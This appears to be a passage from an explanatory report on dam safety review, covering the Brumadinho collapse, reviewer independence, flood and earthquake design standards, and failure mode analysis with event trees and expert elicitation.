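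The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and the mud killed 270 people, many of them Vale workers in the canteen and offices just below it. A panel of experts commissioned by Vale's lawyers found that the dam had shown no obvious signs of distress beforehand. If so, a visual inspection would have helped little, and the low factor of safety was the best warning anyone had. The engineers who calculated it understood its bearing on whether they should sign, so this was not a failure of technical knowledge, as some of the failures at St Francis were.

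The courts have still not decided who is criminally responsible. In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. The case later moved to the federal courts, where it had to start again. In March 2024, an appeals court dropped the charges against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the collapse, and prosecutors appealed. The federal court in Belo Horizonte scheduled evidence hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, so they are due to end more than eight years after the deaths.

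The civil cases have moved faster, at least against Vale. In 2021 it agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion at the time, in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other public authorities. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle a suit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Bereaved families and the town of Brumadinho have sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. The company denies legal responsibility and says its declarations complied with Brazilian rules.

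The main international response was the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, which the United Nations Environment Programme, a council of large mining companies and a group of investors published in August 2020. It requires a mine whose dam could do the most harm to appoint an independent review board, which reports to a senior executive rather than to the site's managers. A separate contractor must do a full safety review of these dams at least every five years, and of other dams at least every ten. The same contractor can't do two reviews in a row. Board members and contractors must certify in writing that they follow good practice on conflicts of interest, and the mine must publish a summary of the main findings.

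These requirements address several of the weaknesses at Brumadinho. A board that could report to senior management might have asked why two firms had found so little margin. But the standard is voluntary, though the council's members have committed to it, and the mining company still selects and pays its reviewers. A written promise to avoid conflicts of interest would have done little to protect the engineer who expected Vale to pressure him.

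### What makes a reviewer independent in fact

The owner pays under all of these arrangements, so payment alone can't explain why some reviews work and others don't. It matters more whether the reviewer also has to satisfy someone else. If a Part 12D consultant's report pleases the owner but is too poor for FERC to accept, FERC may reject the consultant's next appointment. TÜV SÜD's engineers had a client that wanted a signature, and a regulator that had not chosen them and relied heavily on what they signed. A regulator could go further by charging owners a fee and assigning the reviewers itself. Owners would then no longer choose their reviewers, but reviewers might compete to please the regulator, which has its own mistakes to hide after a failure.

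Access to original records may be just as important, because an honest reviewer who sees only a summary will repeat its errors. In 2014, divers at Wanapum Dam in Washington state found an underwater crack about 65 feet long, and part of the concrete had moved. FERC concluded that a simple hand calculation by the owner, the consultants or FERC's own staff could have revealed the weakness beforehand. The reviewers had apparently accepted earlier summaries of the design instead of checking the calculations. METR's reviewers could not have made this kind of check because they had only Anthropic's own report.

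Owners of licensed dams keep a standing file that summarises the design, history and analyses. It saves a new reviewer weeks of searching, but it is also easy to copy. In the corrected outlines of 2023, FERC told reviewers not to copy and paste their description of the project from the file. During a comprehensive assessment, they must check the file against the underlying documents. A periodic inspection doesn't require this check, so a wrong calculation that reviewers miss in one assessment could go uncorrected for another ten years.

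Rotation helps stop reviewers from getting used to odd readings. Under FERC's guidelines, nobody may fill the same role in more than two consecutive inspections of a dam, or in two consecutive comprehensive assessments, and FERC may hold firms to the same limits. But each change of team loses knowledge, and FERC accepts that someone who has just spent months on a comprehensive assessment may be a good choice for the periodic inspection that follows. This compromise seems reasonable, but it only works if newcomers examine the evidence afresh instead of starting from the old team's conclusions.

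Even an independent and well-informed reviewer can miss a fault outside their own field. FERC gives the example of a thin, curved concrete dam 450 feet high in an earthquake zone. Reviewing it would require a structural engineer who understands computer models of such dams and their limits, and a geologist who can judge whether blocks of rock in the canyon walls might slip. A dam that depends on many gates may also need mechanical and electrical engineers. Before Order 880, owners had to send FERC a résumé only for the lead consultant. They must now show that the team as a whole has the expertise the dam requires, although one person may still be enough for a simple dam. When owners in Alaska complained about the cost of flying larger teams to remote sites, FERC pointed to this flexibility and to its power to grant waivers.

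There may not be enough engineers for independent review. A small profession has to supply owners with designers and advisers, as well as reviewers who have not been either for the same dam. Owners' groups warned FERC that strict independence rules would shrink a limited pool of consultants. FERC disagreed, arguing that larger teams would give junior engineers the experience to become lead consultants later.

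FERC did drop one requirement from the draft guidelines: that the facilitator, who runs the workshops on failure and risk, come from a different organisation than the independent consultants. FERC's *Notice of Availability of Final Engineering Guidelines* (2021) gave no reason for the change except "the comments received". In a separate notice, FERC (2021) recorded complaints from commenters on a companion chapter that few people were qualified to do the risk analysis, but it did not say that these complaints were why it dropped the requirement.

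The concession is limited. The eCFR still requires FERC to approve each facilitator in writing. FERC says the owner's staff can't facilitate a risk analysis of their own dam, and neither can anyone who had a major part in its design. Facilitators also don't give risk estimates themselves. But they have to notice when the group is following its most senior member, and may have to stop people from estimating risks they don't understand well enough. That is harder when the senior member is a colleague from the same firm, and perhaps the facilitator's boss.

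## How is a dam designed for floods and earthquakes no one has recorded?

Reviewers cannot judge whether a spillway is big enough until someone decides how big a flood it must pass. The largest flood on record may be far smaller than the largest that could come. Engineers can either estimate the largest flood that seems possible at the site and design for that, or estimate the yearly chance of floods of every size and design for one that is rare enough.

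Since the 1940s, American engineers have mostly designed high-hazard dams (those whose failure would probably kill someone) for the biggest possible flood. Over the past two decades, the Bureau of Reclamation, the Army Corps of Engineers, FERC and a few states have moved towards methods based on probability, according to the National Academies' 2024 review, *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*.

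### From recorded storms to the probable maximum flood

The worst-case method dates from March 1913, when floods killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers working to protect the Miami River valley in Ohio wanted to know how much rain could fall there. They collected records of great storms from around the country and asked which could have happened over the valley.

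Engineers now calculate the probable maximum precipitation, the greatest depth of rain thought physically possible over a given area in a given time. They use this to derive the probable maximum flood, the largest flood judged reasonably possible at the site.

Meteorologists start by selecting storms from a catalogue, and some of its most important measurements were improvised. The area around Smethport, Pennsylvania, had no standard rain gauges when a huge storm struck in July 1942, so surveyors afterwards took more than 400 readings of the water in containers that people had left outside. The highest reading, from a mason jar, was 780 mm in four and a half hours.

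The meteorologists then increase each storm's rainfall to what it might have been in the moistest air that the place could have:

P_max = P_obs × (W_max / W_storm)

where P_obs is the rain that fell, W_storm the water vapour in the air above during the storm, and W_max an estimate of the most vapour possible there at that time of year. They usually cap the ratio at 1.5. If a storm dropped 20 inches of rain from air holding 2 inches of water, and the air there could hold 2.5, the adjusted rainfall is 25 inches.

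The next step is transposition, which means moving the storm to the dam's catchment, the land that drains into its reservoir. If the air over the catchment can hold at most 2.25 inches of water, the 25 inches of rain becomes 25 × 2.25/2.5, or 22.5 inches. Another factor adjusts for mountains, which can increase rainfall by forcing air upwards or reduce it by blocking moisture on its way to the site.

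After doing this for every storm that could plausibly reach the catchment, the meteorologists plot the results by duration and area and draw a smooth curve over the largest. This step, called envelopment, fills gaps where the catalogue has no storm of a particular duration or area.

Hydrologists calculate the flood that the rain would cause. They spread the rain over the catchment hour by hour, subtract what the ground absorbs, add any snowmelt and work out when the water reaches the reservoir. Then they route the flood through the reservoir. In each time step, the stored water grows by the inflow minus the outflow, and the new water level determines how much the spillway releases in the next step. The highest level shows whether the spillway is large enough to keep the dam from overtopping. Two teams that start with the same rain can get different floods, for example because one assumes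 wetter soil before the storm.

### How much of the worst case is judgement?

The rainfall estimate usually depends most on how far meteorologists are willing to move a storm. For the federal maps, they assumed the Smethport storm could occur anywhere in a belt about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. They ended the belt near the western crest of the Appalachians because they thought such storms could not cross the mountains. The National Academies called this plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it. For short storms over much of the eastern United States, the estimate depends strongly on whether the site is inside the belt.

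States have commissioned their own studies since the federal government stopped updating its estimates in 1999. The National Academies report that in several eastern states the new values are 20% to 60% below the latest federal ones, largely because the states' consultants assumed that the Smethport storm and a few others could occur only in limited areas. FERC has generally accepted the state values, while the Corps has kept to federal estimates or studies of individual sites. The lower values may be right, but the science does not settle the matter, and dam owners save a great deal of money when the lower values are used.

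The moisture step assumes that a storm with 25% more vapour drops 25% more rain. In computer simulations, rainfall generally doesn't increase in direct proportion to vapour. Research suggests that the heaviest one-hour rainfall increases by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture, because extra vapour can also strengthen the storm. The error matters most for small catchments that flood quickly, and half of American high-hazard dams have catchments under 20 square kilometres.

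Weather models may make transposition less subjective. *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems* (Mure-Ravaud, 2026) examines a band of very moist air that struck the US West Coast in October 2021. The European forecasting centre runs each forecast 51 times with small differences, and in some of the archived runs the storm went elsewhere. Mure-Ravaud chose the runs with the most rain over two catchments farther north, the Willamette and the Nass, and shifted the starting conditions slightly to increase it. The simulated rainfall reached 119 mm in 24 hours over the Willamette and 98 mm over the Nass. If a storm never reaches a catchment in a large set of runs, engineers have little reason to move it there. However, the method does not estimate the probability of the simulated rainfall.

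### Yearly chances add up

The other approach starts from the annual exceedance probability, the chance that a year brings a flood at least as large as a given size. A "1-in-100" flood has a yearly chance of 1%. If p is the yearly chance, and it stays the same from year to year, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1-in-100 flood has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of occurring in 50 years, or about 39%. A 1-in-10,000 flood has about a 1% chance of occurring in 100 years.

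A 1% chance per century of a flood that a dam could not survive may satisfy the owner of a single dam. But an owner of 100 such dams, far enough apart that their floods are independent, would have a 63% chance of at least one such flood in that century. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a flood it could not survive, about two would fail every year. The National Academies thought the public would probably not accept that rate.

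### Building a hazard curve

A hydrologic hazard curve plots the size of a flood, measured by peak flow, volume or reservoir level, against its yearly probability. An engineer can use the curve to find the chance of a flood that uses the spillway's full capacity or reaches the top of the dam. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) treat the probable maximum flood as one of a nearly infinite number of possible floods. If the dam's failure would do great harm, FERC may want the curve to include floods even rarer than that one.

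Flood estimates start with data from river and rain gauges. Newspapers, photographs and eyewitness accounts can add large floods from before the gauges existed. But according to FERC, readily available American gauge data support estimates only for floods with at least about a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a given year.

Regional pooling adds data from other places with a similar climate. Forty gauges with 50 years of records each provide 2,000 gauge-years, which could include several storms too rare to expect in any one gauge's record. But one storm may hit a dozen gauges at once, so the pooled data contain less information than 2,000 years of records from one place. Someone also has to decide which places are similar enough to include.

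Geologists can look much further back by studying the traces floods leave. A river in high flood backs up into side canyons and drops fine sediment there, and floating debris scars trees along the banks. The US Geological Survey's guidelines, *Historical and Paleoflood Analyses for Probabilistic Flood-Hazard Assessments*, cover the use of such traces. Geologists can date the sediment to estimate when a flood occurred, and use the sediment's height to estimate the flow roughly.

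Engineers can also use ground that has stayed dry to estimate the chance of rare floods. If a river terrace shows no sign of flooding in 5,000 years, they can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a flood reaching it is below about 1 in 1,700. This assumes that neither the climate nor the river channel has changed much in that time.

### Why 150 years of records are not enough

A flood with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year has only a 1.5% chance of appearing in a 150-year gauge record. Its absence is almost no evidence about how rare it is, because a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would also be missing from 86% of such records. If the 1-in-10,000 flood did occur during those years, a simple count would put its yearly chance at 1 in 150, about 67 times too high.

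Engineers therefore fit a curve to the recorded floods and extend it to rarer ones. The choice of curve matters little within the record but enormously beyond it. The table shows two invented curves that agree on the 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 floods. Each time the yearly chance of a flood falls tenfold, the flow rises by 1,000 cubic metres per second on one curve and doubles on the other.

| Yearly chance | Flow if it rises by 1,000 | Flow if it doubles |
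|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 32,000 |

Floods would exceed the capacity of a spillway built for 4,000 cubic metres per second once in 10,000 years on average if the first curve were right, and once in 1,000 years if the second were.

Pooled records and geological evidence narrow the range of estimates but leave a lot of uncertainty. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, analysts estimated the chance of rain heavier than the probable maximum precipitation. According to the National Academies, their estimates averaged about 1 in 21,000 a year but spanned a factor of nearly 1,000. The Bureau of Reclamation defines its hazard curves down to a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, which no gauge or flood deposit can confirm. Estimates for events rarer than about 1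 in a million a year depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve, and a decision should not depend on whether the estimate is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million.

### The 2024 review

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather agency, asked the National Academies to review the worst-case method. The review committee found no compelling evidence, from physics or statistics, that rainfall has an upper limit. Storms had already exceeded some of the official maximums. By rough estimates, the yearly chance of exceeding the official maximums ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, so two dams built to the same standard may have very different levels of protection.

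The committee also found that nobody could calculate a proper statistical error for these values. The catalogue is a biased sample of storms, because surveyors tended to study those that killed people or wrecked railways, and storms over empty country often went unrecorded. Analysts can vary their assumptions and see how much the estimate changes, but this measures only the uncertainty they recognise. If all experts analysed each storm the same way, their estimates would agree, even though the records would still be sparse.

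A National Academies committee recommended keeping the term "probable maximum precipitation" but redefining it as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a stated climate period. It left federal and state agencies to set that probability with dam safety officials, since the choice depends on how much risk society will accept. In the short term, NOAA would improve the storm data and adjust existing estimates for warming. In the longer term, it would run detailed climate models many times and estimate the rare depths from the simulated rainfall. The committee thought this could be feasible within a decade. The simulations would provide far more years of data, but all of it would share the models' errors, and small, violent thunderstorms are among the hardest things to simulate.

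A 1994 National Academies review had found many of the same flaws but advised against immediate, widespread changes, partly because there was no clearly better alternative. The new committee thought computer modelling now offered one.

Progress since then has been mostly preparatory. Mahoney (2026), who leads the work at NOAA, reported in *Project Updates* in October that the agency's public library of extreme storms had grown to 40, from 1996 to 2024. She expected the first of the long, detailed simulations in early to mid-2027. NOAA was still drafting its plan for a working group whose tasks include developing the new definition. The timeline runs to 2030, but the main funding was due to end in September 2026. In late 2025, Mahoney had said it was unclear what would replace it.

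Congress has told NOAA to plan for updated national estimates within six years of the review and at least every ten years after that, according to the law's text on FindLaw. Many dam owners still depend on estimates that are decades old, and the National Academies found that some regions had gone more than 60 years without an update.

### A load that changes during the dam's life

The climate is changing within the life of existing dams, although storms do not adapt to a dam's defences the way attackers can adapt to an AI model's. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so if rainfall rose at the same rate, two degrees would add about 14%. Some modelling studies find that the heaviest hourly rain rises by 10% to 14% per degree, so two degrees would add up to 30%.

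Colorado was the only state that had included climate change in its official estimates by the 2024 review. Designers of two projects there, Gross Reservoir and Chimney Hollow, raised the design rainfall by 7% to allow for moister air between 2020 and 2070.

An increase of 7% can change the probabilities a lot. If every flood on the first curve in the table grew by 7%, the yearly chance of a flow of 4,000 cubic metres per second would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,500. On the second curve, the chance of a flow of 8,000 would rise only to about 1 in 8,000. So the effect of warming on risk is uncertain, partly because nobody knows which curve is right.

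The exposure formula also needs adjusting, because the yearly chance of such a flood is no longer constant. If it rose steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 over a century, the chance of at least one such flood in that century would be about 1.5% instead of 1%. Collecting older data alone can't solve the problem. Ancient flood deposits lengthen the record, but they come from climates that may differ even more from the one the dam will face.

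### Earthquakes

Engineers can choose a design earthquake in the same two ways. For a worst case, geologists identify the faults near the dam, estimate the largest earthquake each could plausibly produce, called the maximum credible earthquake, and calculate how hard it would shake the site. This method can give the same result for a fault that slips every few hundred years and one that slips every 50,000 years, although the first is much more likely to shake the dam during its life.

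A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly chance of shaking stronger than each level, based on the possible earthquake sources and how often earthquakes happen. FERC typically wants these curves to extend to yearly chances of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, with the rarer figure for dams whose failure would do more harm.

The water level matters as well. If a reservoir is high only 10% of the time, and earthquakes are no more likely then, shaking with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of coinciding with high water. An analysis would overstate that risk tenfold if it assumed the reservoir was always high, and would leave out the combination if it assumed the usual low level.

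### Choosing between a worst case and a curve

A fixed worst case is simple to explain and easy to enforce, because an owner cannot avoid it by arguing that the flood is too unlikely to pay for. It has also worked well so far. The National Academies acknowledge that failures from floods beyond the design standard are exceedingly rare. With so many dams in service, this is modest evidence that the standard usually gives better protection than 1 in 10,000 a year. But the standard is easier to bargain down than it looks. The "maximum" fell by as much as 60% after the consultants behind the state studies moved a few storms less far from where they occurred.

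The bigger drawback is that a worst case has no known probability, so nobody can compare it with other dangers. Suppose an owner can afford either a larger spillway or a new filter. The spillway would cut the yearly chance of failure by overtopping from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000, and the filter would cut the yearly chance of failure by internal erosion from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. The filter would reduce the total risk by 25 times as much as the spillway, but a rule based only on the probable maximum flood would favour the spillway. A dam that meets such a rule can still fail under an ordinary load, and Edenville Dam in Michigan failed in 2020 in a fairly modest flood.

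A curve makes the comparison possible, but it also makes it easier for the analyst to reach a convenient answer. Someone who wanted to avoid building a spillway could choose the curve with the thinner tail and defend it with the same 150 years of data. A reviewer should therefore ask for the result under several plausible curves, and ask where the estimate stops depending on observed floods.

Many agencies now use both methods. In studies of some large dams, analysts have drawn a rainfall curve and capped it at the probable maximum precipitation. This stops the curve from rising indefinitely, but it brings back the assumption that the 2024 committee rejected. If the cap is too low, the analysis assigns zero probability to storms that could happen.

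## How do engineers find the ways a dam could fail and put numbers on them?

A flood or earthquake curve gives the chance of a load, but not the chance that the dam fails under it. Engineers can calculate whether a spillway will pass a given flood or a slope will hold. But they have no agreed physical model of internal erosion, which causes roughly 40% of dam failures, and for a long time they judged seepage mostly by eye and experience.

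A potential failure mode is a specific chain of events that leads from normal operation to an uncontrolled release of water. In a potential failure mode analysis (PFMA), a team lists and describes the failure modes of one dam and decides which matter. *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to American military standards of the late 1940s for working out how equipment might break. The Bureau of Reclamation adapted it for dams after Teton Dam failed, and FERC has required it since 2002 for hydropower dams whose failure would do serious harm.

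### Records, site visit and brainstorm

Engineers start with the dam's records. Under FERC's *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2021), a chapter of its guidelines, the owner collects everything available on the dam, including design reports, borehole logs, construction photographs, old inspection reports, and instrument readings plotted over the dam's whole life. The core members of the team read all of it and often find things that nobody now responsible for the dam knew. In one of FERC's examples, a construction record shows that crews dug out all the soil under an embankment, down to bedrock, leaving no foundation soil that could liquefy in an earthquake.

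Next the team visits the dam, looking for places where a failure could start, and talks to the people who run it. FERC wants experienced dam tenders in the later meetings too, because written procedures sometimes differ from what the staff do. Their managers must let them say so without fear of punishment.

A facilitator, preferably someone with little previous involvement in the dam, then leads a brainstorm. The team takes each part of the dam in turn and asks how it could fail with the reservoir at its usual level, in a flood, in an earthquake, or under other loads such as ice. Nobody may criticise a suggestion at this stage, and the facilitator must not say that something "would never happen". The team checks earlier lists of failure modes for anything it missed only after it has finished, because reading them sooner would steer it towards the last team's ideas.

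A brainstorm can take from a few hours to more than a day and may produce over a hundred candidate failure modes. As FERC uses the method, it covers failures caused by nature, wear and mistakes, but not deliberate attacks such as terrorism and cyberattacks.

### Writing the failure as a story

Each failure mode needs a starting event, a step-by-step progression and a description of the breach, preferably with a sketch. A label such as "foundation liquefaction" is too vague to analyse. FERC would want the team to say that an earthquake liquefies a continuous layer of loose, wet sand, found in boreholes between two surveyed points, and that the downstream slope then slides, the crest drops, and water flows over the dam and erodes it.

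The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) include a longer example, about internal erosion at the left abutment of an embankment dam on fractured granite. Water is already seeping through the rock near the surface where the builders injected no cement grout or the grout did not work. When the reservoir reaches a critical level, the flow starts to scour soil from the base of the dam, where the soil meets the rock, on both sides of the underground cutoff walls. No filter catches the soil, so it washes into cracks in the rock and into a tunnel that the builders had used to drain the site.

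The hole doesn't collapse, because the soil above it contains enough fine material to form a roof and steep rock faces help support it. There is also no loose sand upstream to wash in and plug the gap. The upstream and downstream holes join, and the reservoir's full pressure reaches the downstream side. Water bursts out where the dam meets the left side of the valley, and attempts to stop it fail. The outer slope crumbles back until it undermines the crest, and the reservoir's water escapes.

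This description works because it says where each event happens and explains how a leak turns into a breach. An inspector would know from it to look along the left edge of the downstream slope. It also includes only events that make matters worse, and it states them definitely. An engineer can estimate the probability that "the hole stays open", whereas "the hole could stay open" is true of almost any hole. A team that skipped the construction records would probably miss a detail like the old tunnel.

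While writing the story, the team assumes every step happens. It debates likelihood only once the story is complete, because people otherwise tend to drop a failure mode halfway through when one step seems far-fetched. If the water could take several paths, the team treats each one as a separate failure mode, at least at first. FERC warns that teams that lump paths together lose track of which one they are discussing.

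### Weighing the evidence and screening

For each failure mode, the team lists the facts that make it more likely and less likely. In an example that FERC takes from the federal risk manual, a dam leaks only about ten gallons a minute when the reservoir is high, which suggests a sound core. But the reservoir has never come within nine feet of the top of its normal storage, so the small leak is weak evidence of what would happen at the top. The core's well-compacted clay appears on both lists. It resists erosion, but if erosion does start, the clay is strong enough to keep the resulting tunnel from collapsing.

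The team then rules out candidates that are physically impossible or would do no significant harm, and sets aside as "clearly negligible" those with a chance below about 1 in a million a year. If a failure mode already seems to be in progress, the owner must contact FERC within seven days. The remaining candidates are "credible". The team must record why it excluded each of the others, and the next team must reconsider them. Someone who controls the budget may try to persuade the others that an expensive problem isn't credible, and FERC expects the facilitator to resist this.

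FERC's worked example, for a dam called Notur, starts with 50 candidate failure modes. The team judges 27 credible and 15 clearly negligible, rules out 3, and finds that the other 5 would damage the dam without releasing the reservoir. The credible ones include cracks and leaks, but also a lost communication link and a shortage of staff during a flood.

The list of credible failure modes determines what inspectors look for. One failure mode at Notur involves cracks above soft soil, so inspectors check that stretch of the dam for cracks and measure the seepage from it. Another involves soil washing into gaps in the gravel beneath the dam. Nobody can see this directly, so they watch for hollows forming in the slope above and track the water pressure underground. The team also checks whether each instrument is in the right place and deep enough, and whether staff read it often enough. FERC suggests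 that engineers decide whether to act on an odd reading by imagining that the dam has failed and asking whether ignoring the reading would have been justifiable.

### The event tree

To estimate a probability, the team turns the story into an event tree. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a chapter of the risk manual, describes a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event or condition and each branch from it is a possible outcome. Along the path to failure every event has to happen, so if E₁ is the load and E₂ to Eₙ are the steps that follow, the probability of failure is

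P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) is the chance of the third event given that the first two have happened. P(E₁) is usually a chance per year, so the product is too. Engineers call this product the annualized failure probability.

The table works through an invented example for a single internal erosion failure mode.

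| Event, given all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir exceeds its past high in a given year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Erosion starts | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| No filter stops it | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| It progresses | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Intervention fails | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
| The dam breaches | 0.8 | 0.000016 |

The result is 1.6 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 62,500. Without the load, the other five numbers multiply to 0.0008, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* calls the conditional failure probability. Because higher water makes erosion more likely, a full analysis would repeat the calculation for several ranges of reservoir level and add up the results.

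Engineers can easily forget the word "given" and estimate a probability for normal conditions. For example, an engineer picturing a normal day might think that crews would fail to stop a leak 40% of the time. But in this scenario the reservoir is at a record high, and the crews may be working at night in a storm with the access road under water. If the true figure were 80%, the dam would be twice as likely to fail as estimated.

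Small errors in the same direction also multiply. If each of the last five estimates should be 25% higher, the result roughly triples, to about 1 in 20,000. A team can also make a dam look safer by adding steps. Two more steps at 0.5 each would cut the result to a quarter, which is legitimate only if those events are still uncertain once the earlier ones have happened. Reviewers should be suspicious of a long tree in which every branch is set at 0.5.

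### Where the numbers come from

Gauge records help teams estimate the load, but nobody has statistics on how often water scours the base of a dam on fractured granite. Teams therefore estimate most of the other branches by judgement, in a process called elicitation.

The team takes one branch at a time. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Facilitation* explains that the facilitator lists the evidence for and against that step on a flip chart, which is kept as a permanent record, then helps the members choose a number using a scale that matches words to probabilities. A common version runs from "virtually impossible" (0.001) through "very unlikely" (0.01), "unlikely" (0.1), "neutral" (0.5), "likely" (0.9) and "very likely" (0.99) to "virtually certain" (0.999). Without agreed figures, one engineer's "unlikely" might mean 1 in 5 and another's 1 in 100. But people may choose 0.1 because it is on the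 scale when 0.03 would fit the evidence just as well, and that choice changes the final answer threefold.

The members usually discuss their estimates until they reach a consensus, with a range around it. A Monte Carlo simulation can then draw a random value from each range, multiply the values along the tree, and repeat this thousands of times to get a range for the probability of the whole failure mode. The result depends on the experts' ranges, which tend to be too narrow.

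*Subjective Probability* (2019), a Bureau of Reclamation training course, includes "coherence checks" on the estimates. One useful check is to compare them with the record of real dams. France and colleagues suggest that internal erosion destroys roughly 4 in 100,000 modern, well-engineered dams a year. If each of Notur's 11 credible internal erosion failure modes had the probability in the invented example, they would add up to about 18 in 100,000, more than four times that rate. The team would have to explain what makes the dam so much worse than average, or lower its estimates. The same check can expose a team that is too optimistic, though people who know a dam well can easily believe it is an exception.

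The agencies don't claim much precision. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Preface* to the manual warns that the procedures do not provide accurate or precise numerical results. In its *Best Practices and Risk Methodology*, the Bureau says the numbers are less important than understanding what contributes most to the risk and why. In the invented example, halving the chance that no filter works would halve the risk, even if the estimated chance of erosion is off by a factor of ten. But owners also compare the total risk with a limit, and an error that large matters a great deal in that comparison.

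### How much analysis is enough?

Building a full event tree for every failure mode of every dam would take more people and time than most owners have. Agencies therefore start with a simpler analysis and do a more detailed one where the result might change a decision.

At the screening level, one engineer can estimate a dam's risks from existing records while a colleague checks the work. A semi-quantitative analysis needs a team. The members place each failure mode in a likelihood band, typically covering a factor of ten, and a consequence band, rather than calculating a probability for each branch. These bands form the rows and columns of a risk matrix. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Analysis* recommends this as a quick way to rank dams and decide which failure modes to study further. It costs less than a full analysis, but the result is too coarse to compare properly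 with a numerical risk limit.

In a fully quantitative analysis, a facilitated team that includes field staff builds the event trees and estimates the probability of every branch. The team may first need new boreholes, laboratory tests or structural calculations. Even a PFMA alone usually takes several days of meetings, plus the reading and the site visit, and FERC gives owners up to 90 days afterwards to submit the report.

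By 2020 the Army Corps of Engineers had screened all 715 dams in its program, and teams had analysed about two-thirds of them. The Corps kept the most detailed studies for dams with particular problems or planned repairs. FERC's comprehensive assessments include a rough, semi-quantitative risk estimate. The Bureau of Reclamation, which has used risk analysis longest, now evaluates all its dams' failure modes quantitatively.

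Teams can save effort by adapting trees from a Corps database of typical ones, which is the subject of a paper in *August 2025 Webinar* (2025) from USSD, the national society of dam engineers. But a team that does this may describe the typical dam instead of its own, which is also the risk of opening the old lists before a brainstorm.

### The 2020 outside review

After the Oroville failures, Congress ordered an independent review of the risk methods at the Bureau of Reclamation, the Corps and FERC. John France, a consulting engineer who had led the Oroville investigation, chaired the five-member panel. The other members were Gregory Baecher, who later gave the Terzaghi lecture on judgement; Rudolf Jongejan from the Netherlands; Shane McGrath from Australia; and Ali Mosleh, who studies risk and human error in industries such as nuclear power.

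The panel called the agencies' overall direction "appropriate and sound". It found their methods for estimating floods and earthquakes at least as good as normal practice, and agreed that they had to rely on expert judgement for much of the rest. It also thought risk analysis had helped the Bureau and the Corps decide which dams to fix first. FERC was far behind them, with pilot studies finished for two of its more than 1,000 dams. The panel did not examine the engineering models behind particular failure modes, such as seepage or sliding, so its approval of the framework is little evidence that the number for any given dam is right.

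France and colleagues criticized the agencies for screening failure modes in different ways, with no common standard. The Corps kept only the modes that its teams thought were driving the risk, which could leave out modes with slightly lower risk that were still close to the risk limit. They also criticized all three agencies for defining failure as a release of the reservoir. At Oroville, an earlier team had identified the possible collapse of the spillway's concrete chute, then dropped it because the collapse alone would probably not release the lake.

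The agencies also tended to treat events as independent when they were not. Suppose two spillway gates each have a 1% chance of failing to open in a flood. If the failures are independent, both gates fail 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each gate's failures come from losing a shared power supply, both fail about 1 time in 200, or 50 times as often.

The same mistake affects the ranges around estimates. Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. They agree that the chance of both steps happening is 0.05. But a simulation that mixes their answers at random will sometimes multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and sometimes 0.1 by 0.1, which produces a range from 0.01 to 0.25.

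The panel thought the agencies' use of expert elicitation was behind the research. It wanted clear rules for choosing experts, training in probability, and calibration of the kind Brown and Aspinall had tried in Britain. The agencies usually have experts talk until they agree, but the panel generally preferred combining separate estimates by formula. It also urged the agencies to use failure records instead of judgement wherever possible, and to collect data on small incidents, which are much more common than failures. Such data would help most with gates and other machinery, where many similar parts are in service, and less with the foundation of a particular dam.

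Some of the changes came quickly. FERC's 2021 guidelines broadened the definition of failure to include harmful malfunctions of a dam's parts, even when the dam still holds back the reservoir, and set out standard screening steps. In 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation accepted that it also needed to consider serious incidents short of failure.

### When the failure isn't a chain

The panel's broadest objection was that an event tree contains only the sequences somebody thought to write down. Many operating accidents come from unusual combinations of ordinary events, such as a stuck gate, a faulty sensor and an operator who believes the sensor. At Taum Sauk in Missouri, in 2005, water-level gauges had come loose and read too low, so the pumps kept filling a full reservoir until it overflowed and breached. A team could have included that sequence in an event tree only if someone had thought of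 it. FERC acknowledges in its own guidelines that a linear chain makes it hard to capture jumps between paths and hidden dependencies.

Human behavior is the hardest part to include. Most event trees include people only once, near the end, as the step where "intervention fails". But people also choose how high to keep the reservoir, postpone repairs, misread instruments and get used to leaks, sometimes years before anything breaks. France and colleagues found no discussion of human error in the agencies' risk guidelines, and recommended borrowing methods from nuclear power, chemicals and aviation for estimating how often people make particular mistakes. More than 40 such methods exist, with no agreement on one that covers every kind of action. These methods may also work better for an operator following a procedure than for a manager who puts off a repair.

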